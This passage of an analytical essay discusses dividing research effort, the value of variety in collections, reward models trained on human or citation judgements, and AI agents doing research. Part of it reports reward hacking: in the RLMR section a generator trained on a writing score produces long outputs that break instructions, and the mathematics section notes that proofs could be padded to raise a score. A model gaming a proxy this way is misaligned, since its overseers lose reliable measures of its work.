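This advantage is small, and it disappears if the methods tend to fail for the same reasons. Splitting the group is better only if B succeeds in more than a third of the cases in which five researchers on A fail. If the methods fail independently, B succeeds in two-fifths of those cases. But if both methods relied on the same impure sample, they might usually fail together, and the group would do better to put everyone on A.

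*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) tells a similar story about chemists who could either study a molecule with X-rays or guess its structure and build toy models. They all knew that X-rays gave each of them the better chance, so they all used them. They never found the structure, because only the models would have revealed it.

To work out the best division, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed. This simplifies the algebra, though the numbers in the table don't fit it, since 0.7 and 0.4 add up to more than 1. In one version of his model, the first researchers to join a method help the most:

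chance of success with n researchers = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra researchers help. If A has the higher p, the number of the community's N researchers who should use it is:

n = N/2 + (ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

The community should therefore start from an even split and move some people to the more promising method. Suppose there are 20 researchers, k is 0.2, and p is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The formula gives 11.7 people for A, so 12 should use A and 8 should use B, even though A is twice as promising. Their chance of success is then about 0.79, compared with 0.59 if everyone uses A. But if a method achieves little until many people use it, a small community may do better to put everyone on the more promising one.

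Kitcher applied similar reasoning to a choice between two theories, exactly one of which is true. If everyone works on the same theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If enough people work on each, the true theory overcomes its problems with probability p. That settles the dispute, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing the work is then better when:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

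where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the more and less likely theory. Suppose p is 0.5, u₁ is 10 and u₂ is 6. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, dividing the work is worth 3 and concentrating on the likelier theory is worth 2. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, concentrating is worth 6, so nobody should work on the other theory.

In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. Even if du Toit could have worked on the theory without believing it, Kitcher argues, a geologist who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false. She has a reason only if she sees herself as part of a community that is looking for the truth.

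A researcher may not need to be public-spirited to switch methods if there is a prize for finding the answer. When all ten researchers use method A, each has a 0.08 chance of winning. Suppose one researcher working alone on method B would succeed with probability 0.2. Even if she then had only a 0.5 chance of finishing before the others, her chance of winning would be 0.1, so she should switch. Kitcher showed that ambition can bring a community close to the best division of researchers between methods. It can also fail in a large community, where one person switching may not be enough to make the other method work. He suggested that laboratory directors could solve this problem by moving their whole teams at once.

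### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher's model suits research in which scientists compete to find a single answer. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that most research isn't like this, because one discovery usually leaves more to learn about a topic. For example, after one group of chemists had made new DNA bases, a second group built them into a strand of DNA and a third calculated their electronic properties.

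Weisberg and Muldoon represented a research topic as a landscape on a grid. Each square stands for an approach, a combination of a question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The square's height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. Simulated scientists start in the flat areas and learn a square's height only by visiting it or by observing others. The simulations compared three kinds of scientist.

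- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, and step back and try a random direction when it falls.
- Followers favour approaches that other scientists have already tried.
- Mavericks avoid those approaches.

Communities of followers did worse than communities of controls, and communities of mavericks did far better than either. In mixed communities, the mavericks' discoveries helped the followers find more. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal for many research topics.

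Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, attribute these conclusions to errors. They argue that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the simulations don't show that scientists have reasons to divide their labour. They also generalise the landscape model and are sceptical that learning from others helps in complex environments.

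The simulation results also depend on the landscapes used. Weisberg and Muldoon used simple ones and assumed that all scientists agree about how significant each result is. The case for varied projects is stronger than the case for varied kinds of researcher, because the molecule example needs only a calculation with stated probabilities. The claim that ambition will produce the right variety is weaker. Weisberg writes in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his research, that slightly relaxing two key assumptions of models like Kitcher's makes them behave in qualitatively different ways.

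### Readers with different tastes

In the molecule example, variety helps people reach one goal, but in art it can also help because people want different things. Suppose an anthology has room for two of three poems, and its readers form two equal-sized groups with different tastes.

| Poem | First group's rating | Second group's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Q | 8 | 2 | 5 |
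| R | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

If each reader values the anthology by her favourite poem in it, the two highest-scoring poems, P and Q, give the groups 9 and 2, an average of 5.5. P and R give them 9 and 7, an average of 8. The best anthology therefore includes the lowest-scoring poem, even though no reader in this example cares about variety for its own sake.

The philosopher Alexander Nehamas offers a different reason to want variety. In *Only a Promise of Happiness* (2007), he argues that a world in which everyone loved the same things would be desolate, even if they all loved Shakespeare, Titian and Bach. If he is right, variety has value beyond serving different people, because in a world of uniform taste one set of works would suit everyone. If all the readers had the first group's taste, for instance, none of them would miss poem R.

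But Nehamas's example doesn't show that difference is valuable in itself. He thinks people become distinct individuals partly through what they find beautiful, so a world of uniform taste would also have less individuality. It would probably have fewer discoveries too, since people with unusual tastes find works that others overlook. His argument is also more about variety among people than among works. Readers with identical tastes could still fill a library with both tragedies and comedies if they all enjoyed both.

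A better test is to imagine two communities that never learn of each other, each with poems its members love. If everyone enjoyed the poems equally either way, would it be better for the two sets to differ than to be identical? Someone who says yes values difference itself, just as someone might regret the extinction of a beetle nobody had ever seen. Others will see no reason to prefer either case, and Nehamas's argument does not apply here because nobody's individuality or chance of discovery is at stake.

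### Whether AI makes work more alike

Even people who value variety only for its benefits have reason to worry about tools that improve each piece of work but make the collection more uniform. Researchers have looked for this effect in scientific papers and in text written by language models.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model trained for the study used titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers (0.75 per cent) that had used AI. These papers received almost twice as many citations a year as the others.

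To measure how broad a range the papers covered, the researchers used another model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, much as Earle and colleagues did with pictures. For each batch of papers, they averaged the lists and measured the distance from that average to the furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI, and the gap appeared in all six sciences. They also found that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful, which would help explain the clustering.

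An editor who chose papers by their expected citations would therefore tend to favour AI papers and end up with a slightly narrower journal. But the study compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole. That depends on what the scientists who used AI would have written without it, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data was older machine learning, and their evidence about language models is only preliminary. They add that overlapping work can help scientists replicate and extend one another's results. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites their findings but calls AI's net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may help scientists search close to existing work while discouraging them from searching further away.

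The evidence about language models is more striking but harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They measured the answers' similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity of one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

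A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer this only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found about two to three times that share, 61.2 per cent, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

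Neither group compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Without that comparison, the results can't show that language models' metaphors are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests but suspected that most of the answers they received came from language models.

Training a model to write better need not make its writing more uniform. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. During training, their method gives the model hints about the criteria it most often misses, and keeps the answers that score above the model's average score without hints. The model then learns to produce such answers without the hints. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 64.9 to 71.0 on a test of creative writing, and the researchers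 report that the diversity of its writing rose by 5.8 per cent. However, the training reward scored each answer separately and contained no term for diversity. The result suggests that quality and diversity can rise together, but it doesn't show how much of one to give up for the other when they conflict.

### Scoring a whole collection

The molecule and anthology examples show that scoring items one by one can fail to identify the best collection, but a single objective can still score the collection as a whole. The researchers can maximise the chance that at least one method succeeds, and the anthology's editor can maximise her readers' average enjoyment of their favourite poem. In both cases, variety is valuable because it serves the objective, so nobody has to decide separately how much it is worth. Applying these objectives requires knowing how often the methods fail together, or which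 readers like which poems.

A journal editor seldom knows such things about research. She might therefore reward difference directly:

value of a collection = total quality + λ × difference between its items

The number λ is how much quality she would give up for one more unit of difference. Suppose she has room for two of the journal's three papers: A, the replication; B, the new theory; and C, the weaker replication. If accuracy counts four times as much as originality, their quality scores are 38, 28 and 29. She could measure the difference between two papers as the gap in their accuracy scores plus the gap in their originality scores.

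| Papers | Total quality | Difference | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 67 | 3 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| A and B | 66 | 10 | 67 | 71 |
| B and C | 57 | 9 | 57.9 | 61.5 |

The two replications make the higher-scoring pair if λ is below one seventh, and the replication and the new theory do if λ is above it. Two editors who agree about every paper's quality can still choose different papers for an issue because they disagree about λ. This is the usual difficulty of choosing weights for a weighted sum.

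They may also disagree about how to measure difference. If paper A has 30 pages, B has 28 and C has 12, an editor who measured difference by length would choose the two replications for any positive λ. Length is an absurd measure, but more serious ones can conflict too. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors about twelve topics. Answers about "time" were the least varied by the average difference between one model's answers, but ranked in the top two for variety on two measures of how many independent ways the answers vary. Most answers stayed close to the river metaphor but differed slightly from one another in many ways.

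How much a paper adds to a journal issue depends on which others the editor has already accepted. A separate score for each paper can't measure this, even if it includes originality. Originality compares a paper with earlier work, so two submissions that report the same discovery could both score highly, though the second would add much less to the issue than the first.

Scoring every possible collection soon becomes impossible, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 papers from 100. The editor can instead add papers one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the collection's value most. In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that this method reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value if three conditions hold: an empty collection is worth nothing, adding an item never lowers the value, and an item never adds more to a larger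 collection than to a smaller collection within it. The anthology meets these conditions, and the method picks P and then R, which is the best pair. But a theory and the experiment that tests it may each be worth little alone and a great deal together. The third condition then fails, and an editor who adds one paper at a time may miss both.

Some collections may have no correct order, even if we had unlimited time to compare them. One museum might own fifty masterpieces from a single city, and another might own good but lesser works from fifty countries. These collections may be on a par, as Chang thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are.

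## Learning the standard from human judgements

A museum curator can choose which picture to buy without being able to say what makes it better than another. Given such choices from enough people, a computer program can look for patterns in them and predict the next one. This would meet the specification claim, provided that people's choices follow the true order of merit. Nobody would have to award points for symmetry, as Birkhoff did, or agree on weights for accuracy and originality.

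### From pairs of works to a generator

The usual tool is a *reward model*, which is trained to predict human judgements and is then used as the objective for a second model, the generator. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for creative writing in the standard way.

1. People read a request and two responses to it, and pick the better response. Liao and colleagues used 200,000 of these pairs.
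2. A neural network reads each response and gives it a score.
3. A formula turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted chance that a person will prefer the first response. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit people's choices better.
4. The generator writes several responses to a new request, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes responses like the above-average ones more likely and responses like the others less likely.

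The formula in step 3 is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network predicts a 0.73 chance that the person prefers A. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the chance it gave to her actual choice, which is 0.31 if she preferred A and 1.31 if she preferred B.

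A reward model of this kind puts all texts in a single order even if people's preferences don't have one. If readers split evenly between two poems, the best-fitting scores for that pair are equal. But the readers may have split because the poems are equally good, because they are on a par, or because half the readers love rhyme and the other half hate it. If the majority's preferences run in a circle, no scores can fit them all. Being able to train a reward model is therefore no evidence for the ranking claim. The model's accuracy in predicting choices outside its training data is more informative.

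Even a reward model that predicts well can be a poor objective, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. When Liao and colleagues trained a generator on the writing score alone, its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Its score on a test of complex instructions fell from 74.8 to 68.4 per cent, although another language model rated its writing more highly. In one example, which asked for a slogan of no more than 15 words, a slogan that broke the rules scored 9.0 and one that followed them scored 8.9. The people who labelled the pairs had considered whether responses followed instructions, but the reward model had not learned to give this enough weight.

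To fix this, they had a separate model check whether each response followed the instructions, and they subtracted enough points from any that didn't to put it below the group's average. Suppose three responses score 9, 8 and 2, and the second breaks an instruction. Its score is above the average of 6.3, so training would normally encourage it. Subtracting 4 points lowers its score to 4 and the average to 5, so training discourages it instead. With this change, the score on the instruction test rose to 79.0 per cent. The remedy works because a program can check the length of a slogan, but they would have had no such check to add if the reward model had undervalued originality.

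### Citations as votes

Scientists also choose between works when they decide which papers to cite. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's impact in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had at least 8 fewer citations than the other and at least 30 per cent fewer.

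They used these pairs to train language models called Scientific Judge. Each model reads two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one case, a model compared a paper about a training algorithm with one about producing training data, and correctly picked the first. Part of its reasoning was that methods for producing data go out of date sooner.

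The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter version. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both presentation orders, so guessing at random each time would score about 25 per cent.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Which paper has more citations (main test) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Which paper from 2025 has more citations | 71.7% | 83.1% |
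| Which paper got higher scores from conference reviewers | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper got more attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The result for reviewers' scores is the most encouraging. Reviewers usually read a paper before other researchers have had much chance to cite it, so the model seems to have learned something that citations and expert opinion share. Some of what it learned also carries over between fields, since a version trained only on computer science improved at predicting citations in mathematics and physics.

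But these were fairly easy pairs. In the main test, one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many, so a paper with 100 citations would never be paired with one that had 60. If some papers are on a par, many pairs of them probably have similar citation counts, and the test excludes such pairs. The pairs also came from within single fields, so the results don't show whether a theorem is better than a new battery. And the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 Thinking got 81.6 per cent without this training, which suggests that much of the skill comes from training on a wide range of text.

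Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3 per cent accuracy, to train a generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The judge therefore doesn't have to score any idea by itself, but an idea's reward depends on which other ideas the generator proposed.

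The researchers had three other language models vote on which of two ideas had more potential. The trained generator's idea beat the untrained one's for 81.5 per cent of the test papers. When the researchers trained the same generator with a judge that had not been trained on citations, it still won 73.0 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising for a language model's judgements, and training on citations added only 8.5 percentage points. For papers published later in 2025, it added 12.5 points.

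Language models may share biases that scientists don't have, such as favouring confident abstracts, and a generator trained on one model's ratings could learn to score well with the others. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the proposed research. Their experiment is decent evidence that a model can predict citations, but only weak evidence that it can propose better research.

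### Whether citations are the right target

Citations are useful as a measure of worth because they come from people who know the subject, and a researcher who builds on a paper has usually found some use for it. But they accumulate slowly. Tong and colleagues define impact as covering all future years, but they counted citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when those papers were about 7 to 19 months old. A theory that founds a new field after thirty years, like paper B in one version of the journal example, could have fewer citations at that age than a paper that everyone forgets by 2030. Tong and colleagues accept that they may miss papers whose influence comes late.

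Waiting longer wouldn't solve every problem with citation counts. Researchers may cite a paper because its method is convenient, because its topic is fashionable, or because they think it is wrong. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's standard of taste, but Hume counted only the verdicts of good critics, while citation counts include citations from everyone who publishes.

Citations also don't measure truth directly, and Scientific Judge can do little to check a paper's claims, since its input is only titles and abstracts. If two teams reported the same result in the same words, but one had invented its data, the model would have no basis for ranking the honest paper higher. A veritist editor would therefore object to using its verdicts as her objective, however well they predicted citations.

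### What mathematicians single out

Mathematics avoids some of these difficulties because a computer can check that a proof is correct. That leaves the question of which correct results are worth having. Gangloff (2026) studied this question in *What makes a theorem interesting?* by looking at three ways people single out theorems in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof-checking program Lean.

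- Contributors list the main results of each file (3,205 theorems).
- Curators keep lists of important theorems, including a well-known list of 100 and an undergraduate syllabus.
- The community gives some theorems names, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

For each theorem, he measured features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the number of areas of mathematics the proof draws on, and the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of these features, with weights chosen to fit people's selections.

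The table shows how often each method ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same area. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
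| All early features combined | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Early features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as the combination, which is unsurprising because each has exceptions. For example, a routine calculation can have a short statement and a very long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. Adding information about later use to the early features makes almost no difference. For theorems, then, much of what people will single out can be predicted before anyone has used the result, as the specification claim requires.

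### One set of weights

Kuhn thought that scientists could share their criteria and still weight them differently. Gangloff tested something similar by fitting one set of weights to all three groups at once, along with each group's departures from it. He then calculated how much of each group's predictive signal the shared weights keep:

share kept = (result with shared weights − 0.5) / (result with the group's own weights − 0.5)

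For the main results, this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91 per cent. It is 99 per cent for the curated lists and 98 per cent for the named theorems. Areas of mathematics differed even less. Giving each area, such as algebra or probability theory, its own weights produced no better predictions than using the same weights for all of them.

This supports the idea of a largely shared ranking based on several criteria. The more similar the reasonable weights on those criteria are, the fewer pairs they leave unranked, and Gangloff's results suggest that mathematicians use fairly similar weights.

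Gangloff also tested whether individual authors depart consistently from the shared weights, using 500 prolific authors and the results that each chose to state in the introductions to their papers. He divided each author's papers into two halves and estimated the author's departures separately for each half. The two estimates correlated at between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the settings. The correlation was 0.01 for halves from two different authors and about 0.05 for random sets of papers from an author's main field. Individual differences in taste are therefore real and stable, but small. They may still be large enough to reverse the order of two theorems that rank almost equally.

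The shared weights rank a main result below an ordinary theorem in about a quarter of comparisons, and some of those errors could be due to disagreements about qualities that no feature measures, such as elegance. The three groups choose mostly different theorems, even though similar weights help predict all their choices. The features are also probably signs of what mathematicians value rather than things they value in themselves. Mathematicians don't admire a proof for being long, but deep theorems tend to have long proofs. A program that used the score as its objective could therefore raise it by padding its proofs, without making its results more interesting.

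### Why agreement isn't correctness

Gangloff points out that his three groups have much the same training and learned the same famous theorems, so their agreement may reflect either the theorems or the education. He therefore tested whether the weights also work for other communities. In another library, Metamath, the weights from Mathlib were almost as good at predicting which theorems are on the list of 100 as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But they did worse than chance (0.416) for Metamath's theorems with names that don't honour a person, such as the commutative law. Most of these are elementary laws, which people may name because they refer to them constantly.

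Wider agreement makes it less likely that the weights reflect only one group's habits. It can't rule this out, because all the groups in the study are doing mathematics in roughly the same period. Gangloff accepts that he cannot achieve objectivity itself. Hume was sure that good critics would always rank Addison far above Bunyan, and a model trained on the verdicts of Hume's contemporaries might have produced the same ranking.

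A theorem can also be singled out for reasons other than being interesting. It may get a name because a famous mathematician proved it first, or a place on a syllabus because it is easy to teach. Many authors may cite a technical lemma only because their proofs need it, even if none of them finds it interesting. Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different groups, so a pattern found in all the groups is unlikely to come from any one distortion. This is a reasonable defence of the shared weights, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular theorem that is famous for one of these reasons.

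The method also has more trouble with two tasks that matter for discovery, one of which is judging new definitions. For the main definitions in Mathlib, the early features score only 0.609, while later use scores 0.677. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet when someone proposes it. In this respect, a good definition is like the stepping stones in Lehman and Stanley's argument.

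The other task is to choose between versions of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features put the real theorem first in 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent for random choice. This small advantage mostly disappeared with kinds of variants that had not appeared in training.

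### Judging stories

Fiction has no proof checker or citation system, so researchers usually have to ask readers to judge it. Standard reward models seem to predict readers' choices well, but the easiest way to do that is to notice mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that shortcut. They collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, all written by language models, and excluded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with very different lengths. Trained annotators rated each text from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality, style and emotional effect. The test included only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

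Reward models of the standard kind, which produce only a score, picked the better text in 52.7 per cent of pairs on average, where guessing would get 50. On an earlier test that rewards spotting factual errors, unsafe answers and ignored instructions, reward models have reached 95 per cent. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9 per cent on the new pairs. (The English results for two of the standard reward models are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one of them out would raise the average only to 53.5 per cent.)

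One model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, did much better, getting 81.8 per cent of the English pairs and 73.3 per cent of the Chinese ones right. Two other models that reason this way scored between 50 and 63 per cent, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its success. Results also varied widely between genres. One standard model got 82 per cent on Chinese poetry and 22 per cent on English scripts. Some of this variation may be chance, since the percentages suggest there were only about eleven pairs of Chinese poems.

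The low average doesn't show that literary merit can't be learned. Some of these reward models were unlikely to have learned to judge it, including one built for mathematics. The annotators also agreed on most of these pairs, so there was some common standard to learn.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge stories. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. A language model then wrote explanations of why one continuation was better, and the researchers kept about 1,400 that led to the screenwriters' choice regardless of which continuation came first. The researchers trained the judge on these explanations, then on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs for which several language models had agreed on a winner.

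On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for a reward model of the same size that only produced a score and 62.0 per cent for the best general-purpose model. Whether 68.3 per cent is a good result depends on how often screenwriters agree with one another. The judge would be nearly as good a guide to a screenwriter's choice as another screenwriter if two of them typically agreed on 70 per cent of pairs, but a much worse one if they agreed on 95 per cent. Li and colleagues note that people who evaluate creative writing often disagree.

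An imperfect judge can still be useful. The researchers used this one to train a story generator, and trained a second generator in the same way with the score-only reward model. When people compared the two generators' stories for 300 new prompts, they preferred the first generator's 62.7 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than the votes for Scientific Thinker's ideas, because people made the final comparison.

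### Clear cases and new work

The percentages for science, mathematics and fiction can't be compared directly. Many of the theorem comparisons paired a main result with a routine lemma, and the citation test required a large gap in citations, whereas the fiction test removed the most obvious differences. Stories may be harder to judge than papers, but a citation test restricted to equally competent papers might also produce results close to chance.

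The experiments also leave out most of the pairs on which the ranking claim is in doubt. Tong and colleagues dropped papers with similar numbers of citations, and Ying and colleagues dropped texts that their annotators rated equally. Gangloff's data record only whether people singled out a theorem, so they can't show which of two main results is more interesting. The experiments support a limited form of the specification claim, namely that a model can learn to recognise clear differences in what a community values. The support is strongest for theorems and citations and weaker for fiction.

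Curated lists also offer some evidence about later judgements. Gangloff trained a model on earlier versions of the lists and had it rank the theorems that were not yet on them. The theorems that curators added over the next two and a half years typically ranked above 87 per cent of the others. However, most of them were already standard results, so the model was predicting which familiar theorems curators would add.

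Work that changes people's standards is a harder test for a reward model. A model trained on the choices of exhibition organisers before 1917 would probably have rejected Duchamp's *Fountain*, as the organisers did. Retraining it on later critics' opinions could correct the verdict, but only after critics had changed their minds independently of the model.

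## Fixed and changing objectives in automated research

Fixed objectives have worked best in automated research on tasks where a program can test an output directly, without a model of human taste. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to computer programs, scores each new program automatically and builds on the ones that do well. For a sorting task, for example, a computer could check that the list came out in order and count the steps. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among many systems that have made progress under automatic scoring. It also mentions experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of small language models.

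A step count meets the specification claim for the narrow question of which program sorts fastest. It can also guide a search, because a program that saves one step scores slightly better than its parent. A proof checker that answers only "valid" or "invalid" gives less guidance. It rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense, so a search needs another way to choose which failed proof to continue.

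### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a proof-checking program.

The title of that article gives the number as 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.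 OpenAI had been stricter with a smaller release in August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that its model had formalised every argument in Lean.

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but even with a complete set of Lean proofs, someone would still have to check that each formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Lean also accepts any valid proof, whether it settles a famous conjecture or a routine exercise, so passing Lean does not show that a result is important. OpenAI's staff dealt with importance separately. They supplied the problems and published the results that the company judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

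### Questions without a checker

Most research questions have no test for the right answer. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ too much from the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

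The two agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. They were much worse at deciding what evidence would answer the question. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no signal of that kind could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

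Both agents had automatic reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed fatal faults beside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and didn't redesign the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic reviewer could be used to train better researchers. They can't say whether theirs was reliable, since a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected these two papers.

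Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to different ones. But a second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. The agents don't seem to have been gaming their instructions. They dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results.

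An agent could choose experiments by a general rule, such as measuring where its leading explanations disagree most. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how this rule can miss a discovery. Two agents had to find the equation that connects a measurement to three inputs. The true curve had a peak covering 7 per cent of one input's range, and the starting data all lay outside it. Simple curves fitted to those data agreed in the region of the peak, so the rule gave no reason to measure there.

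| How experiments were chosen | Runs that measured inside the peak | Runs that found the equation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 82% expected | not tested |
| By Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| By GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Both agents chose their own experiments, but GPT-6.1-Sol stayed much closer to the points where the proposed explanations disagreed most. It used most of its measurements to separate curves that differed by less than the measurement error. Both agents also preferred to test whole numbers, which made them miss peaks between those values. The experiment shows that an objective based on the explanations already proposed can steer an agent away from evidence against all of them. It doesn't show how often this happens in real research, because Cang deliberately placed the peak where data were missing.

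At OpenAI, people still make most decisions about what to investigate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. This is the company's own account of what researchers delegate, which may be less than the agents could do.

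### Why the highest scores disappoint

Researchers often optimise a proxy when no program can check what they care about. Goodhart's law then becomes a problem, because the proxy can stop tracking what it stood for even if nobody tries to cheat.

Suppose a paper's score is its true worth plus a measurement error, and the two are independent and have the same distribution, centered on zero. A paper that scores 4 then has an expected worth of only 2, because worth and error each account for half of the score on average. Similarly, if two dice total 10, each shows 5 on average. An editor who takes the scores at face value will overestimate her top papers, which are typically worth half their scores.

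If worth and error both follow bell curves, there is a general formula:

expected worth = score × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of error)

The variance is the square of the typical distance from the average. If errors are typically twice as large as differences in worth, their variance is four times as large, and a paper that scores 4 has an expected worth of 0.8. The editor should still choose the paper with the highest score, because a higher score means a higher expected worth, but she should expect its worth to be lower than its score.

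Rare, large errors do more damage than ordinary ones. For example, worth and ordinary errors might always lie between −3 and 3, while a bug adds 100 points to the score of one paper in a thousand, regardless of its worth. If an editor picks the highest-scoring of ten papers, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them has the bug, so the score will usually help her. If she picks the top ten from 10,000, she will probably get mostly papers with the bug. Their worth will be little better than average, so she would have done better with a smaller search.

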